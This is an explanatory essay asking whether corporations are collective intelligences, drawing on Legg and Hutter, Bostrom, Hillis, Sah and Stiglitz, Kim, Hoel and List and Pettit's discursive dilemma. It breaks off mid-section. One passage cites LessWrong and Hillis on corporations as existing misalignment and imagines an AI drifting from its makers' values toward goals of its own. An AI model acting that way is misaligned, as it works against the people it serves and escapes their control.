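# Are corporations a form of collective intelligence, and what would that mean for AI?

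## What does it mean to call a company an intelligence?

Large companies design aircraft, run hospitals and move food between continents, though no single person in them understands more than a part of how it all happens. Some computer scientists, philosophers and writers on artificial intelligence conclude that such a company is itself an intelligence, made up of people. Others, including many economists, answer that a company is only people under contract to one another, and that "the company decided" is a convenient way to describe what some of them did. The dispute matters for AI because a company may be the closest thing to a superhuman artificial agent that people have lived with so far. Whether it is close enough to learn from depends first on what "company" and "intelligence" mean.

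### What a corporation is

A company, or firm, is any business organisation. A corporation is a company that the law treats as a person separate from the people who own and run it. *Foundations of Corporate Law* (Armour, Hansmann and colleagues, 2017) lists five features that business corporations share in almost every market economy: legal personality, limited liability, transferable shares, delegated management under a board, and ownership by investors.

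When two sisters incorporate a bakery, the bakery, rather than either sister, owns the ovens, owes money for the flour and can sue the landlord. If one sister runs up gambling debts, her creditors cannot seize an oven or force the bakery to sell up and pay out her share. Lawyers call this entity shielding. It gives the miller more reason to trust the bakery's promise to pay for flour, because his claim on the ovens comes before those of the sister's creditors. Limited liability protects the sisters, because if the bakery fails, the miller can take the ovens but not their houses. Limited liability is newer than the corporation. It became standard for English joint-stock companies only in the mid-nineteenth century, and Californian shareholders did not have it until 1931.

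The people in a corporation have four roles, though in the bakery the sisters may fill all of them. Shareholders put in the capital, vote for the directors, and can sell their shares without interrupting the business. Directors sit on the board, which, according to the teaching note *What Is a Corporation*, controls the firm's affairs and oversees its managers. Managers run the business from day to day and sign contracts that bind it, which shareholders cannot do just by owning shares. Staff do most of the work, under contracts with the corporation itself. The corporation keeps its debts, contracts and ovens even if all of these people leave.

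Economists often describe a firm as a "nexus of contracts". Armour and colleagues prefer "nexus for contracts", because the corporation is the common party to its contracts. This gives little support to the view that a company is something over and above its people, since they treat legal personality as a "handy label" for a bundle of rules about property, authority and lawsuits. They see no functional reason to deduce further traits of personhood from it, such as ethnicity or civil rights. A bakery's status as a legal person determines who owes money for its flour, but leaves open whether the bakery thinks.

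### Intelligence, with or without a mind

The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition of intelligence that would fit people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots alike. They collected and examined more than 70 existing definitions, according to the review *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), and boiled them down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They also gave the idea a mathematical form, which assigns a score to an agent π:

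Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), with the sum taken over environments μ

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in the environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that generates that environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most, and an agent that excels at one narrow task and fails elsewhere scores low. Nobody can compute K in general, so nobody can calculate a company's score. The definition can still cover companies because, as *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) makes explicit, it places no restriction on an agent's inner workings. The agent need only take in signals, including a reward, and produce actions. It can be made of neurons, silicon or sales departments. It does not have to be conscious, which means having experiences such as pain or the look of red.

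Some kinds of success are not good evidence of intelligence, though. Legg and Hutter remark that if intelligence were judged by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. Similarly, the fact that a company has lasted two centuries on a royal monopoly or an oil field doesn't show that it is intelligent.

The definition also assumes an agent with goals. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) describes intelligence as a property that "an individual agent" has in dealing with its surroundings, but people disagree about whether a company is a single agent with goals. We can avoid that question by setting the task from outside. Animal psychologists can't tell a rat what they want from it, so they reward it for some behaviour and watch how well it learns. Similarly, a customer can order a bridge, with a date and a budget, and see whether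 the company delivers it. This tests how well the company solves problems without assuming anything about its goals.

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems by combining the work of its members. The members don't have to be clever, and no one has to be in charge. *Ant colonies* (Moffett, Garnier and colleagues, 2021), which compares colonies with human organisations, reports that an ant has roughly 250,000 neurons and about twenty kinds of behaviour. Yet a colony comes to concentrate on the richest or nearest food, although no ant compares the options. Ants that find food lay a scent trail. Scent builds up faster on trails to rich sources, where more ants go, and on short trails, where ants make the round trip sooner. Unlike colonies, firms have executives who try to see the whole, but Moffett and colleagues add that a chief executive also relies on subordinates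 to summarise what is happening.

### Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence

*Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes three kinds of intelligence far above the human level. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, gives examples. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster, so it might write an operating system in a minute. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and gets its power from dividing work among them, such as designing every part of a smartphone at once. A quality superintelligence has thoughts that people in practice cannot have, however many of them try. The closest human example is general relativity, which Einstein worked out but ten thousand average physicists working together probably would not have.

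Companies come closest to the collective kind. They are no quicker than individual people and often slower. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, the American retail chain. An employee may stop the thief, but no faster than one person can act. Any contribution from the organisation came months or years earlier, when people there worked out the procedures and incentives that put the employee near the door.

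Bostrom would still not call any existing company a collective superintelligence, because he reserves the term for systems that would vastly outperform today's groups. The economist Glen Weyl used a different standard in a talk at Harvard in November 2025. "Superintelligence is already all around us", he said, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. He counted corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because all of them have capabilities that individual humans lack. He and Bostrom need not disagree about what companies can do, since Bostrom's comparison is with existing groups and Weyl's is with a single person.

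### Three claims that run together

People who call a company an intelligence may mean that (a) it solves problems no individual can, (b) it is an agent with judgements and goals of its own, or (c) it is a mind with experiences, so there is something it is like to be Toyota.

The claim about problem-solving is hardly in doubt, since companies design and make smartphones. But making a phone is not evidence of agency. Millions of strangers buying and selling bread keep a city fed, which is a hard problem, yet few people think that the bread market believes or wants anything. To support the claim about agency, someone would have to show that a company's judgements or aims can differ from those of its members and still guide what it does. Philosophers discuss this question under the name "group agency". Even if a company had agency, that would not show that it experiences anything. A chess program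 works persistently towards checkmate, but hardly anyone supposes that it minds losing. Experience is also possible without much problem-solving ability, since a mouse very probably feels pain.

In practice, people move from claims about what corporations can do to claims that they have minds. Weyl attributed the abilities of corporations and religions to a "collective self-awareness", which sounds like a claim about minds. One of his examples was Kaizen, the Japanese system in which factory workers who received well-chosen information about the wider production process got better at improving their own step of it. That is good evidence of problem-solving, but no evidence that anything larger than a worker is self-aware. *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, an essay from Edge, an online salon for scientists, makes a similar mistake when it calls corporations "sociopaths"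 for pursuing their missions without love or care for people. The word implies a mind with something missing, but a corporation may lack love simply because it has no mind.

### From Hobbes to Hillis

Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by describing the state as an "artificial man" that people build for their own protection, bigger and stronger than a natural one. Magistrates were its joints, reward and punishment its nerves, counsellors its memory, laws its reason and will, and sovereignty its soul. Since Hobbes's sovereign is a human being or an assembly of them, the state's will is always the will of one or more people. He had less regard for corporations, which then included chartered towns as well as trading bodies, and compared them to worms in the state's entrails.

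Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), applied the idea to modern organisations in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He wrote that when an organisation uses people as "cogs and levers and rods", it matters little that they are flesh and blood, and he counted bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations among such machines. He worried that they would fulfil people's wishes too literally. He thought a corporation was as dangerous as the monkey's paw in the story where a father wishes for a sum of money and receives it as consolation for his son's death at the factory. In Wiener's view, people could cause this kind of harm by putting a badly chosen question to a corporation, even if it had no goals of its own, and he held those people responsible.

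In *Brain of the Firm* (1972), the British management consultant and cyberneticist Stafford Beer proposed a design for company management based on the human nervous system. Operating units regulate themselves, as organs do, while other functions settle conflicts between them, supervise the whole, watch the outside world and set policy. The model covers how information and control should flow, so a firm could follow it fully without feeling anything.

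The American inventor and computer scientist Danny Hillis (2015) connected these ideas to thinking machines in *I Think, Therefore AI*. He wrote that people designed governments and corporations to serve them, but the designs were imperfect and the organisations "developed goals of their own". In a later talk, *Emergences*, Hillis (2019) described corporations and nation states as early artificial intelligences, superhuman in some respects and weak in others. He called them "probably not conscious", so he was attributing agency to them without claiming that they have experiences.

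Hillis adds an account of information technology to the older writers' work. He argued that corporations could not get very big before information technology because they could not hold together. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that the East India Company had grown very big and held together. He later explained that schools taught its clerks uniform writing and arithmetic, so that any clerk could replace any other, and that this was an information technology too. Brooks's argument seems stronger, but computers did reduce employees' discretion. Hillis observed that an employee could once ignore a policy that made no sense or was unkind, whereas now the software contains the policy and the employee cannot help a customer even if he wants to.

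Hillis's evidence that corporations have goals is weaker. He points out that they do not serve exactly what their founders, shareholders, employees or customers want, and he cites Facebook, whose business model gave rise to conspiracy groups that nobody at the firm had decided to create. But an outcome nobody chose is not necessarily a goal of the corporation. No driver wants a traffic jam, and a traffic jam has no goals. Hillis also appeals to Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle of cybernetics. He states it as a rule that a controller needs as many states as the thing it controls, and infers that no individual can control a corporation. In that form the rule is too strong, because it implies that a rider cannot steer a horse. She can do so without keeping track of every muscle because she cares only about where the horse goes.

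### A warning and a reassurance

The comparison appeared early on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in the risks of AI. *The UFAI among us*, a post whose title abbreviates "unfriendly AI", imagines an AI that outsources parts of its tasks to people. It asks whether such a system would be any less likely to drift away from those people's values, and answers that readers probably already belong to one, a corporation. The science-fiction writers Ted Chiang and Charles Stross later brought the same warning to a wider public. Used this way, the comparison presents companies as an existing example of misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its makers or the people it affects want. Hillis concluded that instead of writing laws of robotics for hypothetical machines, people should work out how to build such laws into corporations, which "ought to be an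 easier job".

Others who make the same comparison are more optimistic. Edge's essay concedes that corporations have done great damage but still counts them "a great force for good", so machines of the same type need not be a nightmare. In the discussion after the 2019 talk, the psychologist Alison Gopnik made a similar point, saying that corporations and nation states arose with industrialisation, and that people on average then became healthier and had fewer accidents. The averages support her, but industrialisation also came with vaccines, sewers and factory laws, some of which governments imposed on unwilling companies, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to companies. Hillis replied that the question is one of the balance of power, which technology may be tipping towards corporations.

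*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, another LessWrong post, quotes the AI-risk researcher Luke Muehlhauser, who denied that organisations are superintelligent on the grounds that none of them beats humans at everything from composing music to proving theorems. The post replies that only the skills relevant to an entity's goals should count. That standard is too weak, since a pocket calculator would count as highly intelligent for doing arithmetic, its only purpose. It also leaves out breadth, which is central to Legg and Hutter's definition. A better reply is that companies acquire breadth by hiring. A firm that needs a composer can employ one, though this gives it no more than a composer's abilities.

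The warning and the reassurance both assume that companies are capable agents, but neither requires that companies feel anything. Hillis expressed both in 2015. He wrote that seven billion people could not feed themselves without organisations, that these organisations had grown beyond anyone's capacity to fully understand and control them, and that thinking machines would be "like that, only more so".

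## Is a company more than the people in it?

The common objection that a company is just a lot of people doesn't settle whether it is an intelligence, because "just" is ambiguous. The reply that a brain is just a lot of neurons, and brains think, has the same problem. "Just" could mean that a company contains nothing besides people and their equipment, that anyone who knew each employee well enough could work out what the company will do, or that any good explanation of what it did is ultimately about particular people. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others, and the best-known argument for doing so comes from physics.

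### More is different

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that one set of fundamental laws governs all ordinary matter, including human minds and bodies, but denied that anyone could therefore reconstruct the universe from them. He pointed out that physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity for 30 years before they explained it. In his view, psychology is not applied biology, nor is biology applied chemistry, because each science needs its own concepts and generalisations.

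His argument depends on symmetry. The relevant laws do not distinguish left from right, so in quantum mechanics a molecule in an unchanging state cannot be lopsided. This holds even for ammonia, which chemists draw as a lopsided pyramid, with a negatively charged nitrogen atom on top of three positively charged hydrogens. The nitrogen atom slips through the triangle of hydrogens and back again, turning the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. An unchanging state of ammonia has to be an equal mixture of the two pyramids, and that mixture is not lopsided.

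Heavier molecules flip less readily. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy as ammonia, flips a tenth as often. In theory, phosphorus trifluoride should flip eventually, but chemists had not seen it flip at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms does not flip at all, and all the sugar molecules that living things make spiral the same way, even though the laws of physics still favour neither direction. Some crystals would have exactly the same energy if their charges were arranged the opposite way, but they are too large for heat or quantum effects to switch them within the age of the universe. Physicists call this broken symmetry. A chemist needs to know where a sugar molecule came from, as well as the laws of physics, to say which way it spirals.

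Companies have something similar. An engineering firm could work equally well in inches or millimetres, and nothing in engineers' psychology favours either. But once the firm's drawings, tools and suppliers all use millimetres, a single engineer who switches to inches will make parts that don't fit. Someone who knew each engineer's abilities and temperament, but nothing about the firm's past, could not tell which unit it used.

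This is only an analogy, and Anderson warned that there may be "no useful parallel" between simple physical systems and complex cultural ones. He would say only that taking a system apart is generally much easier than predicting it from its parts. Anyone who wants to apply his argument to companies has to show that companies have regularities that persist as the staff change and that depend on how people are organised, so that describing each employee separately would not reveal them. For a company to count as a cause, these regularities must also explain events that a description of the employees leaves unexplained. Physics can't establish any of this, and companies are probably less rigid than crystals. Anderson's sharpest results hold for systems so large that physicists can treat them as infinite, whereas a company may have twelve employees. Employees, unlike atoms, can also understand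 the system they belong to and get its policies changed.

### What stays when the staff leave

Suppose the sisters' bakery is now forty years old. The sisters have sold their shares, and everyone they hired has left. The bakery still sells the same rye loaf, owes money on its building and closes on Mondays.

Philosophers describe such cases with two terms, supervenience and multiple realisability. One set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ unless the second does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* gives the example of a picture of the Mona Lisa from a dot-matrix printer. The dots determine the picture, so changing the picture requires changing at least one dot. A state is multiply realisable if different underlying arrangements can produce it. Hunger for fish, for example, involves different neural activity in a shark and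 in a person.

In *Rescuing Ontological Individualism*, Guala (2022) describes the received view among philosophers of social science as a combination of two ideas. The first is that the facts about individuals fix all the social facts. The second is that many different sets of individual facts can produce the same social fact, so a generalisation about firms or social classes may hold even where no simple generalisation about individuals does.

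The bakery's turnover is a weak example of multiple realisation, though, if each new baker learned to shape loaves exactly as her predecessor did. Guala borrows a comparison from the philosopher Larry Shapiro, who argues that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not two different ways of realising a corkscrew, because all that matters for pulling corks is that both metals are rigid. Replacing one baker with another who works the same way is like changing the metal. A more convincing case would be a bakery that replaced hand kneading with a machine and its order book with software, and still made the same loaf.

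The debt and the loaf also persist for different reasons. The law assigns the debt to the corporation, whoever works there. The loaf persists because of what the economists Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, call routines. These are regular ways of doing things that embody what a firm can do, roughly as skills do for a person. Much of the knowledge in them is tacit, meaning that people can use it without being able to state it, so routines tend to last and are hard to copy exactly. In Nelson and Winter's theory, competition selects among routines.

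At the bakery, the night baker leaves the dough at a certain stage, the morning baker judges by feel when it is ready for the oven, and the driver comes at six. A new morning baker learns to do what her predecessor did because she finds the dough at that stage and the driver complains if she is late. AcaWiki's summary of Nelson and Winter's book describes routines as a firm's memory, but adds that this memory ultimately resides in what individuals know. The routine survives when people leave one at a time, but if they all leave on the same night, nobody can make the loaf in the morning, even though the bakery still owes money. The routine depends on having enough bakers who have learned it, rather than on any particular baker.

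A company also depends on things other than people. The philosopher Brian Epstein argued in *Ontological Individualism Reconsidered* that facts about individuals do not determine all social facts, and he later gave an example that Guala quotes. In it, Starbucks is short of money and underinsured. One night a power surge breaks the refrigerators in a number of shops, the milk spoils, and the company's assets no longer exceed its debts. Starbucks has become insolvent while its owners, employees and accountants are asleep.

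Guala replies that individualists need to defend their view only for the properties that scientists use to predict and explain, and that Epstein counts too many things as social facts. Insolvency looks like a hard case for this reply, since it helps to predict closures and lay-offs. Guala could perhaps say that the closures begin only when someone wakes up and finds out about the insolvency. A simpler response, with which he has some sympathy, is to include the refrigerators, so that a company supervenes on people, their relations and their equipment. This still leaves nothing mysterious about the company.

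It is harder to say which facts about the people belong in the description. *Supervenience of the social?* (2013), a post on a blog about the philosophy of social science, asks whether "the states of the individuals" means every characteristic they have, known and unknown, or some definite list. *The micro and the social* (2025), from the same blog, adds that earlier social arrangements have shaped people's minds. The morning baker's feel for dough is a fact about her, but she learned it at the bakery. This is consistent with supervenience, but it means that a complete account of her psychology would already contain a good deal about the firm, so individualists gain less from supervenience than they might hope.

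### The same reviewers under different rules

The bakery stays much the same while its people change. In an example from economics, the people are the same but the company is different.

In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) model an organisation that must choose among good and bad projects using reviewers who make mistakes. A reviewer can tell a colleague only whether a project seems good or bad. Suppose there are two reviewers, and each accepts 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. In what Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both reviewers accept it. If each accepts a project with probability p, it goes ahead with probability p², so the firm accepts 64% of good projects and 9% of bad ones. In a polyarchy, either reviewer can accept a project alone, and the second looks at whatever the first rejected. The probability is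 then p + (1 − p)p, so the firm accepts 96% of good projects and 51% of bad ones.

Which arrangement earns more depends on the projects. Let a be the share of projects that are good, x₁ the gain from a good one and x₂ the loss from a bad one, and let p₁ and p₂ be a reviewer's chances of accepting each kind. The hierarchy earns more when

a · x₁ · p₁(1 − p₁) < (1 − a) · x₂ · p₂(1 − p₂)

The two arrangements give different results only when the reviewers disagree, so the inequality tests whether a project that splits them loses money on average. If half the projects are good and a good one gains 100, the hierarchy does better when a bad one loses more than about 76. The table shows the average result per proposal for losses above and below that point, excluding the cost of the reviewers.

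| Arrangement | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Result if a bad project loses 100 | Result if a bad project loses 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% | 25.0 | 32.5 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree | 64% | 9% | 27.5 | 29.8 |
| Two reviewers, either suffices | 96% | 51% | 22.5 | 35.3 |
| Two pairs: a pair must agree, either pair suffices | 87% | 17% | 34.9 | 39.2 |

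With two reviewers, a firm that catches more bad projects also loses more good ones. With four reviewers in two pairs, it accepts more good projects and fewer bad ones than any of the reviewers would alone. If we treat each group of four as a single reviewer and arrange four groups in the same way, the sixteen people accept 94% of good projects and 6% of bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz note that enough levels would make the screening perfect, as long as the reviewers' judgements are better than random. Firms don't add that many levels because reviewers cost money.

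The arithmetic holds only if reviewers make their mistakes independently. If they all learned the business from the same person and always make the same mistakes, the firm accepts 80% and 30% under every rule, so the structure makes no difference. Real reviewers may also get careless when they know that a colleague will check. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how well actual firms choose, but they show that firms made up of equally able people can have very different judgement.

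Structure can also affect who the people are. In Sah and Stiglitz's model of succession, each member of a polyarchy picks his own successor, while the senior member of a hierarchy picks his own and his subordinate's. The hierarchy is more likely than the polyarchy to end up with two competent people, and also more likely to end up with two incompetent ones.

### The individualist's answer

Individualists about firms hold that everything true of a company can be stated and explained in terms of individual people and their relations. In *Economy and Society* (1922), the sociologist Max Weber supported this view by arguing that sociologists try to understand what an action means to the person who does it, and that only individuals mean anything by what they do. He accepted that lawyers may have to treat a company as a person with rights and duties, but he thought that for sociologists it is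 the result of the organised acts of particular people. He also recognised that people often act as they do because they believe in such things as the state, but he attributed those beliefs to individuals.

In *Historical Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1957), the British philosopher J. W. N. Watkins wrote that explaining one large-scale phenomenon by another, such as inflation by full employment, is incomplete. He argued that a "rock-bottom" explanation has to derive the phenomenon from the dispositions, beliefs, resources and interrelations of individuals.

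The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling applied this outlook to companies in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). They described the firm as a legal fiction that serves as a "nexus" for contracts among individuals. They said that its behaviour, like a market's, is the outcome of many people pursuing conflicting aims. Jensen and Meckling thought that people often mistakenly treat firms as persons, though economists rarely do this with the wheat market. When a company takes a foolish risk, their approach is more useful than calling the company greedy, because finding out who gained, who bore the loss and what the contracts rewarded often suggests a remedy.

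Watkins's list includes interrelations, and the rule that both reviewers must agree is one of them. Suppose that Ana and Ben review loans at a bank under this rule. Neither can release money without the other's signature, and their contracts may even include this requirement. An individualist can therefore accept all of Sah and Stiglitz's arithmetic. It is a problem only for someone who describes the reviewers one by one and leaves out the relation between them.

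But the rule applies to whoever holds the two posts, not to Ana and Ben in particular. The bank had it before Ana arrived, and cashiers who have never met her follow it. An individualist can reply that a post is only a pattern in what people expect of one another. The cashier waits for two signatures because she expects trouble from her manager if she doesn't, the manager expects trouble from the auditor, and so on. That seems right as an account of what a post is, but it hardly explains why the bank refused a loan any better than "it needed two signatures and got one".

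An account based only on contracts also leaves some things out. The morning baker's contract may give her hours and wages, but it can't describe her feel for the dough, because she couldn't put that into words herself. Jensen and Meckling could treat that feel as part of the labour she sells. But the bakery works because her habits fit the night baker's, and neither of them sold that fit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* separates two claims made by people who reject individualism about explanation. The weaker claim is that social science needs some explanations in terms of social wholes. The stronger is that such explanations sometimes need no account of the individuals underneath. The reviewer example gives some support to the idea that we need to refer to the firm and its rules. It gives no support to the idea that we could leave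 out the individuals, since the firm's 64% and 9% came from each reviewer's 80% and 30%.

### Do the people already do all the causing?

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim devised an argument that threatens even a modest role for the company. He aimed it at people who say that mental events are distinct from brain events and yet cause behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as four claims that are plausible one by one but seem unable to be true together. With companies in place of minds, they run as follows:

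- Some events have company-level causes. For example, the bank's two-signature rule caused it to refuse a loan.
- Every such event also has a sufficient cause in what individual people thought and did.
- The company-level cause is distinct from the individual-level one.
- No event has more than one sufficient cause at a time, except in cases of overdetermination, as when someone drops a match in a house at the moment lightning strikes it.

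The rule would not exist without people to follow it, whereas the match and the lightning are independent of each other. So if the people's actions were enough to produce the refusal, it seems that the rule either is not distinct from them or has no effect.

The encyclopedia raises the question of whether the problem applies to sciences such as sociology and economics as well as to minds. If it does, it is also a problem for individualists. People consist of cells, and cells of molecules, so by the same reasoning the refusal would be due to particles rather than to Ana and Ben. An individualist who uses the argument against companies needs a reason why it doesn't also apply to people.

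Kim gave a partial answer in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), where he allowed that a whole object can have causal powers that none of its parts has. A ten-kilogram table has effects that no smaller piece of it has, although its mass consists simply in its parts having certain masses and forming a table. In the same way, Ana, or at least her body, can have causal powers that none of her molecules has. The same seems true of the bank. Having two reviewers who must agree is also a matter of parts with certain properties in a certain relation, so on Kim's own terms it could have effects that neither reviewer has alone. But the bank's power is then nothing distinct from the organised people, which an individualist will readily accept.

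Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) suggests another way to take company-level facts seriously without adding extra forces. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. Under these rules, a certain shape of five cells, called a glider, moves diagonally across an empty grid, one square every four steps. Gliders are not part of the rules, but someone who has noticed them can predict the grid far ahead with hardly any calculation, instead of updating every cell. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it permits a description shorter than a full list of the data, even one that is sometimes wrong. "The bakery shuts on Mondays" easily meets this test. The test is generous, since tides and traffic jams also meet it, and it leaves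 open whether a pattern causes anything.

List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, agree with individualists that political phenomena result from what individuals think and do. But they argue that if a social regularity would survive changes in the individual facts that produce it, an explanation has to mention the social level. Suppose Ana approved the loan and Ben refused it. The bank would still have turned it down if Ben had refused for some other reason, or if Ana had been the one to refuse. If either reviewer's approval had been enough, the bank would have lent the money. The rule that both must approve therefore made a difference, as did Ben's refusal, but his exact reasons did not. Other cases favour the individual level. If the bank refused because its founder disliked the applicant, and anyone else in her post would have approved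 the loan, then attributing the refusal to "bank policy" would miss the cause.

This also offers a way out of the exclusion argument, which treats a cause as something sufficient for its effect. Given the circumstances, everything that went on in Ben's head that morning was enough to produce the effect, but most of it was irrelevant. If a cause is something that makes a difference to the effect, the rule and Ben's refusal can both be causes, just as a locked door and a lost key can both explain why someone spent the night outside.

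Hansson Wahlberg, a philosopher at Lund, objects to defending social-level explanations by appeal to multiple realisation. He argues that this assumes each particular social state is identical with some state of individuals, and that the terms of social science do not fit that assumption. The bakery's debt may be an example, since it is hard to name any people whose condition is identical with the debt. If he is right, "realisation" is a poor word for how companies depend on people. But we can still answer List and Spiekermann's question, because we can ask whether an outcome would still have happened with different people without deciding whether social states are identical with states of individuals.

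*Causal Emergence 2.0*, by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2025), tries to measure how much a higher level adds. Hoel begins with a thermostat that reads 20°C. We could predict the reading from the exact state of every particle in the room. The room's temperature was necessary for that reading, but the exact particle state was not, because many other states would have given the same reading. Hoel scores a description of a system by how reliably each state leads to a particular next state (determinism) and how little the effects of different states overlap (specificity). The determinism of a state is 1 − H/log₂ n, where H is the uncertainty in bits about what comes next and n is the number of states. One version of his overall score averages determinism across the states, adds specificity and subtracts 1.

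Suppose a claims desk has three clerks. Every morning each open file goes at random to one of them, while files in the archive stay there. A file can thus be in four states. If Ana has a file today, each of the three clerks is equally likely to have it tomorrow, so each clerk's state has a determinism of 0.21. The archive's is 1, and the average is 0.41. All four states are equally common destinations, so specificity is 1 and the overall score is 0.41. If we merge the clerks into a single state, "at the desk", every file stays in the state it is in, and the score rises to 1. Hoel calls such a gain causal emergence. In the theory they published in 2013, he and his colleagues looked for the one level with the highest score, whereas the new version counts every level that adds something. On the new version, a company could have causal structure at the level of clerks, desks and divisions all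 at once.

*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of this research, reports the philosopher Dewhurst's objection that Hoel has found better causal explanations but no "genuinely novel causal powers". The claims desk example supports this objection, because the desk's advantage came from randomness in how the clerks handled files. If they had passed each file round in a fixed circle, their own score would have been 1 and the desk would have had no advantage. Hoel discusses a general form of the problem in *When the map is better than the territory* (2016). If every state at the lowest level of physics had exactly one possible cause and one possible effect, no higher level could score better. He answers that the theory would still help scientists choose a level when they cannot observe or control the lowest one precisely. That is a good reason to talk about companies,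 since nobody can observe employees precisely, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the company must add something to a perfect description of its people.

The survey lists other difficulties. The score treats all the states as equally likely, with no empirical basis for preferring that assumption to others, and some ways of merging states give ambiguous results. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, examined over a dozen measures from fields including philosophy, statistics and genetics, and found causal emergence with all of them, so the effect is unlikely to be a quirk of one formula. But the calculation still requires the probabilities that link each low-level state to the next. For a company, that would mean knowing how every combination of employees' states today affects every combination tomorrow. The measure therefore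 clarifies what it would mean for a company to be the right level of description, but we can't yet use it to determine whether any actual company is.

### What "just people" can still mean

A company is more than its people in the sense that their individual abilities alone don't determine what it can do. Someone could know exactly how well Ana and Ben judge projects and still not know whether their firm accepts 9% of bad ones or 51%. Particular people are also not always the best explanation of a company's behaviour. When other people in the same jobs would have produced the same result, the company's rules and routines explain more.

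But an individualist can concede both points and still hold that a company consists only of people, their relations and their equipment. Nothing in Anderson, Sah and Stiglitz or the replies to Kim counts against that. How much disagreement remains depends on what the individualist means by "relations". If relations include posts, rules and routines that stay in place when people leave, individualism is very probably true, but it rules out little of what its opponents wanted to say.

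The reviewers matter more than the metaphysics to the question of intelligence. Four fallible people in two pairs choose better than any of them does alone, which is a modest case of collective intelligence but not yet of agency. A group whose judgements differ from its members' would be better evidence of agency, and this can happen when a committee votes on several connected questions.

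## Can a company believe or want something that none of its members do?

In 1979 the American philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation can have intentions of its own, an argument summarised in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026). French pointed to what he called the corporation's internal decision structure, made up of an organisational flow chart and rules for making decisions. This structure combines the intentions and acts of individual people into a corporate decision, and an observer can then describe the same events as things the corporation intended.

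Suppose the three directors of a sawmill raise their hands to vote for a new saw. Their raised hands count as the sawmill's decision to buy one only because of the company's rules. One director may have voted for the saw because her cousin sells them, and another because he wanted to go home. According to the proposal they approved, the sawmill is buying the saw to cut more timber, but that reason might not have motivated any of the directors.

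The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez objected that actions always originate in a corporation's members, whose intentions the corporation carries out and may shape. He later added that people literally have intentions because they have conscious minds, whereas groups have them only "as if", either by analogy with people or because somebody, such as a legislature, declares that we should treat them that way. French's argument has another weakness, because we can easily redescribe what people do without identifying a new agent. For example, two people can become a married couple by signing a register, but this doesn't create a third party who gets married. A better argument for corporate judgements would show that a company can reach a different answer from its members even when all of them answer the same questions honestly.

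### Three directors and a safety device

The sawmill's directors, A, B and C, are considering a device that stops a saw as soon as it touches skin. They agree that the company should buy it if the danger is serious and the device works, and not otherwise. Their opinions are as follows.

| Director | Is the danger serious? | Does the device work? | Should the company buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
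| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent. But if the board decides every question by majority vote, it will conclude that the danger is serious, that the device works and that the company should not buy it, which contradicts the policy all three directors agreed on.

The board could avoid this by voting only on the danger and the device, and deducing what to do from the results. Under this method, called premise-based voting, the company buys the device although two of the three directors are against it. With conclusion-based voting, the board would vote only on the purchase, and the company would not buy the device. But then the board has no agreed reason for its decision. If a worker who loses a finger asks why there was no device, B will say that it doesn't work and C will say that the danger was slight, and a majority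 of the board rejects each answer.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager first described this problem in courts, where judges may have to decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it and whether he is therefore liable. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) called the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that reasons together about connected questions.

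One of their examples goes further than the sawmill. Three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. They will do so if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims and accepts the other two. All three therefore oppose giving up the pay rise, but each claim wins by two votes to one, so under premise-based voting the company gives it up.

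So a company can reach a judgement that every one of its members rejects, even if nobody lies or reasons badly. In practice, members who noticed this would probably talk it over and vote again. It is also unclear how often such conflicts occur. If each of the sawmill's directors were equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views about the danger and the device, independently of the others, the conflict would arise in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or about 9%. Real directors read the same reports and talk to one another, so the true figure could be quite different.

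### Why a better voting rule does not help

Majority voting might seem to be the culprit, but List and Pettit proved that a very wide range of rules have the same problem. They considered rules that meet three conditions:

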